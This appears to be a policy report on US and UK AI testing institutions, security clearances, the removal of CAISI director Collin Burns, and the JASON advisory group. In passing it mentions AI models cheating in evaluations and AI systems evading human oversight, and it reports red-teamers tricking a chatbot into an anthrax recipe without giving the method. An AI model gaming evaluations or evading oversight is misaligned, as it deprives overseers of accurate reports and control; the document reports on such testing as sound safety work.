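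Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he and others had been briefed and that the matter was urgent, but that they couldn't give all the details yet. His advice, also quoted by Tsai, was to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common system. Outside engineers deciding how soon to replace their companies' encryption can't check whether he is right, so they have to act on trust.

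Seeing research results first would also give the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to use a new flaw rather than let anyone repair it. According to VandeHei, it warned the public this autumn sooner than even the companies had expected, which counts against that suspicion. But the companies already knew about the weaknesses and could have spoken up. If the NSA controlled who could do the research and saw every result first, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had kept a flaw for itself.

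A clearance requirement would create another long wait. If it took effect on 1 January 2027, an American cryptographer at an AI company who applied that day for a Top Secret clearance could expect an answer around 1 September. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced the vulnerable encryption in their own systems by then.

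## The removal of Collin Burns from the US AI testing centre

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, its AI testing body, but he lost the job within days, in April 2026. He had done research at two of the companies whose models CAISI tests, and he was reportedly removed because the White House objected to one of them. An applicant who fails the vetting for a security clearance can read the criteria and appeal, but Burns had no such process.

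### What CAISI had built by spring 2026

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and people expected it to shift from safety towards speeding up AI. But it kept testing models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

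Its stated priorities did change. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list five: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None is explicitly about the danger that a model might deceive its makers, though "secure deployment" could cover it.

The centre was small, but Transformer reports that many people in Washington rate its technical talent among the best in government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. A loan of another $10 million, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

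By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write, and testers who see only the refusal can't measure that ability.

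CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that includes the NSA and Los Alamos. Experts from the member agencies can join CAISI's evaluations and regularly comment on them. A civilian office with two dozen staff could therefore draw on specialists in cryptography and nuclear weapons whom it could not have hired.

The centre had testing agreements with five companies by early May. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May. Under the new agreements, the centre can examine models before their public release and arrange testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google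 Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will undergo classified tests, but NIST describes such tests only as possible.

As CAISI director, Burns would have seen unreleased models from competing companies and worked with intelligence agencies that rarely talk to AI safety researchers, so the post looked like an unusually good way for a safety researcher to gain trusted standing.

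### Four days in April

Burns was well qualified, and Transformer calls him "highly respected". At OpenAI he was first author of a 2023 study of whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people will face if AI systems become more capable than humans. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024.

Only part of the timetable is certain. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* on Thursday 23 April that the Commerce Department had picked Burns and then changed its mind. The department also told Mitchell that it had selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Several outlets say Burns held the job for four days, which would mean he started by about Monday 20 April. Fall joined about a week after the *Washington Post* reported that officials had asked Burns to resign, and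 by 5 May the department was quoting Fall as director.

The department gave almost no explanation. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership, and neither he nor the official mentioned Anthropic.

According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the *Post* reported more bluntly that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. This is slightly odd, because his LinkedIn profile listed the job, and whoever chose him at the Commerce Department must have known about it. The department probably appointed him, and the White House looked at the appointment properly only afterwards.

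Accounts also differ on whether Burns ever started the job. Mitchell reported that he was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall, and a correction notes that an earlier version of her story said he would leave CAISI. Transformer reported that he was removed four days into his tenure, and ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the government hired the director and fired him within days. Both accounts could be true, since a new federal employee can spend the first week on forms and briefings. But the onboarding account suits the department better, because dropping a candidate sounds much less drastic than firing a director.

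None of these accounts mentions whether Burns held or had applied for a clearance, and none reports that anyone refused him one. Four days would hardly have been enough for a normal clearance decision, since contractors' Top Secret cases take eight months on average. None of the thirteen adjudicative guidelines covers having worked for an American company that the President dislikes. The White House didn't need the guidelines, because it could have the department choose somebody else. The episode is therefore evidence about political acceptance, but it doesn't show how adjudicators would treat someone with Burns's background.

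### Anthropic's dispute with the administration

By April, when Burns lost his job, a dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude had already led President Trump to tell federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Not all of them complied. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview that month, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system helped persuade Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, to reopen contact with the company. Relations broke down again within weeks. The White House said that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos, and it threatened the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline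 in June. Personalities also mattered. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had not done well at appreciating "the ideological differences".

### Chris Fall and the decisions of June

Fall looked like a much safer choice. He had never worked for Anthropic, and he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and led on national security at the White House science office. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, where many staff hold clearances. He had very likely held a high clearance, although coverage of his appointment doesn't mention one.

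Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on what the model could do when the government moved against Mythos and Fable in June, and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The results apparently had little effect on the decision. *Politico* named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded. Two of them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his under secretary for export controls, came from Fall's department, but none came from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the company had switched the models off.

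CAISI was just as peripheral, by Transformer's account, when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

David Sacks had given up his job as the White House's AI chief earlier in the year for a seat on the President's council of science advisers, but Transformer still lists him among the people the President listened to during the Anthropic decision. Ryan Baasch, an economic official, was arguing for similar views inside the White House. Unlike Sacks, Fall apparently had very little influence, despite holding the relevant job and having a laboratory's test results.

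Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from unnamed people with reasons to play up their own part. A test result can also shape a decision made without its author present, if a minister's aide passes it on. Transformer itself mentions reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing standards the White House was drawing up.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, though the department hadn't said so in April, when it announced him as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Raman had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates, and the department expected to name somebody in the coming weeks. In early November, the centre still had no permanent leader.

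### CAISI's position now

The centre, now called CAISSI, still does useful work. Besides the draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people, NIST lists practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced models. The centre's research blog has a post on models that cheat in evaluations. But the centre stopped publishing on new American models in June, when the White House halted its public reports.

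Its formal role in secret work also looks limited. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks and to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. Its agreements with companies allow classified testing, but Trump's June order put the NSA director and two other officials in charge of the classified benchmark.

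The administration plans to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

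Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen. Decision-makers may well start to listen to the three officials, while outsiders have less reason to believe what the centre publishes. The officials' former colleagues at NIST might lose influence.

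Good contacts at the White House may not last. Wiles, who was the undisputed coordinator of AI policy for eight months, is no longer chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff upheavals left. An expert who had spent those months earning her confidence would now have to start again with somebody else. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's office also sets the rules for judging clearances, so one official now has authority over both AI coordination and the vetting of AI experts.

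### Three explanations for the removal

Hostility to Anthropic fits the timing and the only specific objection reported. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but there are no reports that this bothered anyone. Christiano, another former OpenAI employee, was still at CAISI months later.

The evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests, though, because much of the coverage could be repeating one newspaper story. MeriTalk credits the *Post*, Axios wrote only that Burns was "reportedly" pushed out, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* states the Anthropic connection as fact. Transformer more carefully says that people attributed the removal only partly to antipathy towards the company. The hostility also had limits. Less than two weeks after Mitchell's story, a spokesperson confirmed to Axios that Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI was continuing. The administration was apparently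 willing to test Anthropic's models, and to use them at the NSA, but not to put a former Anthropic employee in charge of the tests.

A reasonable worry about conflicts of interest would produce the same pattern. Burns would have received unreleased models from Anthropic's competitors shortly after leaving Anthropic. Google might well have hesitated to hand over a model with its safeguards removed. Burns may also have owned Anthropic shares, although nobody has reported whether he did.

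The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are milder than dismissal. An official can sell shares, and federal ethics rules normally keep him out of specific matters involving a company he worked for within the past year, unless his agency authorises him to take part. If Burns left Anthropic in April 2026, a deputy would have handled its models until April 2027. That would have been awkward, since Burns would have missed the decision on Mythos and Fable, probably CAISI's most important of the year, but the department could have foreseen this before it chose him. If a conflict of interest had been the real reason for removing him, the department could have said so without embarrassment, but it gave no reason.

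A rule against hiring recent employees of AI companies would be fairer than an objection to Anthropic alone, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about the newest models. The government could then recruit from universities and nonprofits, whose researchers have fewer conflicts of interest but usually less experience of how companies build these systems.

The White House could do this so easily because CAISI has a weak place in government. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, and neither agencies nor companies have any legal duty to act on its findings. Lutnick had also invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him about six months before October, roughly when Burns joined and left. Reuters doesn't give the exact date. If the invitation came first, two White House officials already had a say in running the centre when Burns was being considered.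 If it came afterwards, it may have been an attempt to avoid another such embarrassment.

Most likely, Burns lost the post because of his job at Anthropic, and would have had trouble getting officials to listen to him even if he had stayed at CAISI. The centre's weakness can't explain why he in particular had to go, because it was equally weak when it employed Fall. Fall had no connection with Anthropic, so his having so little influence can't be explained by hostility to the company. But this comparison covers only two directors, and Fall may have been ineffective for reasons specific to him.

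On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do what it already does "a little bit better". A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, but nothing Transformer describes in either proposal would stop a White House from removing the next director after four days.

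## The UK AI Security Institute and the British intelligence agencies

Britain and the United States both founded AI testing bodies in November 2023, but the British one has had much more influence over its own government. It grew out of a taskforce that the Prime Minister announced in April. By September, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Few of its researchers seem to have needed a high-level clearance to start work.

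### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined as chair in June. The science department that housed the taskforce had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, and he had paused his PhD to join.

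Eleven weeks later, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report and announced its new name. It had hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and put their combined experience of frontier AI at more than 50 years, up from three. It also named seven members of its advisory board:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
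- Paul Christiano, who had co-founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later joined CAISI
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who was helping to prepare the Prime Minister's AI summit

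Christiano, an outside safety researcher, was advising the British government alongside the head of GCHQ. The taskforce didn't say whether the board discussed anything secret, so he may have been a trusted adviser without seeing a classified file.

ARC Evals, which later became METR, and researchers at RAND also agreed to help assess risks before the summit. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks under Heidy Khlaaf, who has since criticised Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

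The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and had more than 30 technical researchers after a year, according to UK AISI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers have since scrapped the science department but kept the institute.

### British vetting levels and times

British officials also need a sponsor to apply for vetting. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) handles the applications. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives UKSV's targets, and the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page gives the usual residence rules.

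| Level | Who needs it | Usual UK residence | Target for 85% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | People who work near public figures, enter certain sensitive sites or handle information useful to terrorists | At least 2 years | 25 days |
| Security Check (SC) | People who use Secret material | At least 2 years | 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | People who use a lot of Top Secret material | At least 10 years | 95 days |

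Officials who merely work alongside people with Top Secret access also need DV, according to a former civil servant in The Times' *What is developed vetting?* (2026). For a few posts, an enhanced form of SC allows occasional, controlled access to Top Secret material. *National security vetting UK*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, gives the example of overseas posts with a high risk of espionage.

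UKSV used to miss its targets badly. In 2022–23, 72 per cent of SC cases took longer than 25 days. Unfinished DV cases had reached 14,600 in June 2022. The National Audit Office calculated that there would have been about a third as many if UKSV had been on schedule.

UKSV's performance has apparently recovered. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2025) reported that UKSV now consistently met its targets. When a parliamentarian asked for the average time at each level, Jarvis repeated this in *Vetting* (2025) and declined to give averages.

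The available figures are therefore patchy. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* states that 75 per cent of clearances take no more than 38 calendar days. Some employers add their own stage. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) sets an aim of deciding DV cases within 95 days after UKSV has finished, so an applicant there could wait 190 days even if both bodies met their targets.

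Britain still looks much faster at the lower clearance levels. An American contractor's Secret clearance takes 197 days on average, nearly eight times the British target for SC. This comparison overstates Britain's advantage, because the British target covers only 85 per cent of cases and leaves out the slowest.

### What the institute requires of its researchers

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for researchers to attack the safeguards of leading AI models. According to the notice, *Misuse Red Team*, successful candidates had to pass two checks before their appointment: a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, an ordinary pre-employment check of things such as identity and the right to work. The institute strongly preferred people who were eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), and would state any higher requirement in the relevant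 job advertisement.

A candidate can be eligible for a CTC without holding one, so a researcher could apparently start after the baseline check while the CTC was still in progress. Some jobs at the institute need no vetting.

Citizenship is much less of an obstacle than in the United States. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and it sponsors visas. Xander Davies, who helps lead the red team, is American.

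Suppose Anjali, the invented Indian researcher who can't get an American clearance, moves to London for one of these jobs in January 2027. She could start once she passed the baseline check. She would usually meet the residency requirement for a CTC or SC in January 2029, and for DV in January 2037. If she had stayed in California, she might have got a Top Secret clearance in 2030, ten years after she arrived. She would wait about as long in Britain for access to its most sensitive secrets, but in the meantime she could test unreleased AI models for the government.

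Other employers ask for more vetting. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is headquartered. The post required eligibility for DV and a pre-screening check by the government's "Defence and Security Partners". In the United States, CAISI listed SCI clearance for a biologist who would test AI models and work with other agencies.

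The British institute can require less vetting because much of its work involves commercial models and published science. Staff with higher clearances, or partners in the defence ministry, can presumably compare the results with secret information. This arrangement gets researchers into government quickly, but it doesn't help someone with only a baseline check who needs to read an intelligence report.

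### Work with GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it. He had been in government since 2007, and his official UK government biography, *Interim Director*, mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents.

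Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His return may help the institute's standing as much as his appointment did, because GCHQ now has a senior official who has spent about a year with the institute's researchers and should know which of them to consult. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute.

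The institute's most regular partner on cyber risks is probably the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on AI's scientific abilities that could have military uses, and with the Home Office on crime.

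Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 showed how quickly ministers could use the institute's work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement. The institute found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before.

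On 15 April two ministers warned businesses about the threat in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The head of the NCSC gave a similar warning in the *Financial Times* (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). British companies could act on both warnings without having any staff with a clearance.

The institute and the NCSC are working out how the government should respond if AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause a serious incident. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

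### What it publishes and what it keeps back

The AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal. In a recent study published on its website, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute has also published research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, and it gives away Inspect, its software for testing models.

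The UK AI Security Institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. One reason is to prevent misuse. The newspaper watched four of the institute's experts trick a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax, and agreed not to name the system. Publishing the trick before the company could fix the problem would have helped anyone who wanted the recipe.

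Outsiders can't tell how much of the private research concerns dangers like this and how much would merely embarrass a company or a department. They also get conflicting accounts of what the AI Security Institute itself can see. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development on its *About* page, but The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train the top models. Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

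### Staff and budget compared with CAISI's

The institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, compared with roughly $15 million for CAISI in 2026. Transformer says the institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Using LawAI's 2025 count of slightly over 20 people at CAISI, the staff ratio would be closer to five to one.

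The New York Times reports that the institute has £360 million in government backing. That sum must cover several years, since it is nearly five and a half times the annual budget. The article also puts the total workforce at roughly 100, which is hard to reconcile with more than 100 technical staff. The institute may have been growing, or the newspaper may have rounded.

The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion and has more than £15 million for research grants. It pays most new researchers between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what AI companies offer, and some of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars.

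### Where its standing came from

The institute began to gain standing before it had useful results to show. The director of GCHQ joined the advisory board when the taskforce's research team was less than three months old and had hardly tested anything. But the taskforce had the support of the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the science secretary, and Sunak had persuaded leading AI companies to promise the taskforce access to their models.

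The institute also had managers whom senior officials already knew. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. A researcher from Redwood Research might have struggled to get a meeting with the deputy national security adviser, but Ilott probably wouldn't have.

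Money mattered mainly because it let the taskforce hire and equip researchers. Even with ample funding, the taskforce would have had little standing if no minister had listened to it, but without the money Ilott would have had few researchers to bring into those meetings.

The institute has probably kept its standing because of its results. It has served three prime ministers, and survived a change of governing party and the end of its parent department. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but Britain's contribution was public.

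In 2025 Keir Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) states that she stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair.

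Leung had previously led a team at OpenAI. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the taskforce, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could have been worth $900 billion by May 2026. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake would have grown to about $2.25 million, before dilution from new shares. Selling let Hogarth keep his job. The White House didn't publicly offer Burns a similar remedy before he lost his job at CAISI.

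Senior backing was probably the most important of these causes, because it came first and led to much of the rest. CAISI also had talented staff and testing agreements, but it lost influence when the White House stopped listening to it. Two countries are a small sample, though, and a British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can protect a favoured office more easily than an American commerce secretary.

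### When the White House intervened

The institute's standing in London didn't guarantee it access to American models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies".

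Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that OpenAI had let the UK AI Security Institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute has no regulatory powers and relies on voluntary access, so it couldn't compel either company.

On 12 October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for this. He was "very confident" that access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). British vetting would have made no difference to the dispute, since the White House objected to the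 order of testing, not to anyone's reliability.

### Has the institute's agenda narrowed?

Critics think the institute has moved too close to the security agencies. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national-security uses of AI. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) saw Beaumont's appointment as a further step away from safety and towards security and defence.

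*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that "securitisation", or treating something as an urgent threat, lets governments justify leaving decisions to a small group and telling the public less. The article mentions the institute's new name as one sign of this, but it mainly criticises American control over who may use advanced models.

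The government has replied that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. Kyle confirmed that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and said other programmes in his department were handling those. But he wrote that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still lists alignment, control and AI's influence on people among its research areas.

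The critics are right that the institute's remit excludes some harms. Its work on anthrax and cyberattacks will do little to help a person rejected by a biased hiring system. On loss of control, however, the evidence so far goes against the critics. In October the government said it would consider using its cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute's place in the security system may have helped put that danger on ministers' agenda.

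It is harder to judge whether the institute avoids questions that would annoy the agencies. A researcher who wanted to study the risks of GCHQ's own AI systems, for example, might need the agency's permission both to begin and to publish, and the public would probably never learn that she had asked.

Parliament has had some trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In July the Commons Business and Trade Committee requested one for its inquiry into AI and work. The institute took almost two months to reply and then proposed a date when members would be away, according to *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of complaint from the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

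## JASON, a standing group of cleared outside scientists

A group of physicists founded JASON in 1960. It is the closest precedent for outside experts who keep their university posts while advising the government on secret work. Its members depend much less on any one official's goodwill than J. Robert Oppenheimer did. Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the design of the first atomic bombs, got his clearance in 1943 because a general insisted on it, and lost it in 1954. Even so, JASON has nearly closed twice after falling out of favour with a sponsor.

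### Oppenheimer's clearance

Army security officers distrusted Oppenheimer because his wife, his brother and several friends had belonged to the Communist Party. He was already running the Los Alamos laboratory when General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, overruled them. On 20 July 1943, Groves ordered them in writing to clear Oppenheimer without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have", because the project could not do without him.

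By 1953, Oppenheimer had made enemies by opposing a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. That December, President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets. After hearings the next spring, a three-member board found him loyal and unusually discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority.

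The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision against J. Robert Oppenheimer by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway. The majority said they had not relied on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. They cited "fundamental defects in his character" and his continuing association with Communists. Among other things, he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion that scientists pass information to the Soviet Union.

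The government had known most of this for years, and the commission had itself cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The biggest change was that officials no longer wanted him as much. The rules had also tightened, and Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as it then stood. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

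### How JASON works

Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, describes JASON as a group that created itself in January 1960, when about 20 physicists, mostly theorists, came together to advise the government on nuclear matters. A founder's wife took the name from the Greek myth, and it isn't an acronym.

JASON's own leaders choose new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to go. In 2011 it had 30 to 40 members, all with Top Secret clearances. The Pentagon now puts the number at about 70, in a contracting notice reproduced on the procurement website HigherGov as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

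A study begins when a government agency brings JASON a question and pays for the work. JASON wants specific, answerable questions and doesn't advise on policy. Members meet for six weeks in the summer in La Jolla, California, where they argue, calculate and write a technical report. In 2011 the group had five to ten sponsors at a time. The Energy Department, a Pentagon research office and the intelligence agencies supplied about 60 per cent of the questions.

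JASON paid its members $850 a day in 2004, when they could earn ten times as much advising industry. Many take part because they enjoy one another's company and care about the country's security. In 2011, the group's main difficulty was persuading busy scientists to give up six weeks every summer.

MITRE handles the administration under a Pentagon contract. The contractor's duties include managing clearances up to Top Secret/SCI and special access level and maintaining a SCIF, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). This arrangement would solve most problems for Ruth, the invented safety researcher with a clean record and no sponsor. If JASON invited her, she would have an organisation to handle her clearance and a room where she could read classified material. She could keep her job at the nonprofit, though she would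 still have to wait for the vetting.

JASON isn't expensive by government standards. Judging by a HigherGov contract record, the Pentagon had committed about $46 million under the contract in the five years to March 2026, or roughly $9 million a year for administration and studies. That is well below CAISI's budget for 2026.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and in 1995 the Clinton administration had to decide what kind of test ban to accept. Some Pentagon officials wanted a treaty that would still allow small explosions, up to the equivalent of about 500 tons of TNT. They feared that without these tests, ageing weapons might stop working without anyone knowing.

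JASON examined each type of weapon due to remain in the arsenal. It also considered whether more underground tests of various sizes would add much to confidence in those weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* records. The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and several veteran designers from the weapons laboratories worked alongside the academics.

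Much of the argument depended on boosting. The first stage of a modern weapon contains a little deuterium and tritium gas. As the plutonium explodes, the gas fuses and makes the explosion much stronger. If boosting fails, the first stage may be too weak to set off the second. A test too small to start boosting therefore provides little evidence about whether the whole weapon will work.

A 500-ton test would be more informative because it would reach the beginning of boosting. But JASON concluded that such tests would add to long-term confidence only if the country continued them indefinitely, and the treaty would then limit the size of tests rather than ban them. Engineers could make the weapons more robust without testing, for example by replacing the gas more often. JASON judged that the government could have high confidence in the existing weapons if it kept inspecting them and studying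 how they aged.

The government published JASON's summary and conclusions in August 1995 and kept the full study secret. On 11 August, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the following year, though the Senate later refused to ratify it.

Finkbeiner credits the JASON study with allowing Clinton to sign the test ban treaty. That may slightly overstate its role, because Clinton cited assurances from the Energy Secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories in his announcement. JASON probably mattered most by weakening the technical case for small tests. Uncleared physicists could have explained boosting, but they couldn't have looked up how much margin each weapon had. The laboratories had those figures but also had an institutional interest in testing.

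### When JASON disagrees with a sponsor

JASON has often given sponsors unwelcome answers. It advised that an electric rail gun small enough to fit on a tank would depend on too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the army's programme. Another study helped to end the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new nuclear weapon that the George W. Bush administration wanted. In 2008 intelligence officials asked about the military significance of high-frequency gravitational waves. JASON told them that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat.

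However, the sponsor has considerable control over who can read a study. According to Finkbeiner, between half and three-quarters of the studies are classified. Agencies can restrict the others. In 2018 JASON wrote an unclassified report on satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. When someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, officials classified it.

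A dispute over plutonium this summer shows how much power a sponsor has. Congress had ordered a study of how fast the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, called pits, are ageing. The NNSA was planning to make at least 80 new pits a year, with $25 billion tentatively budgeted for one of the factories. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), an unclassified summary dated March, found that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes so far "do not call into question present weapons performance".

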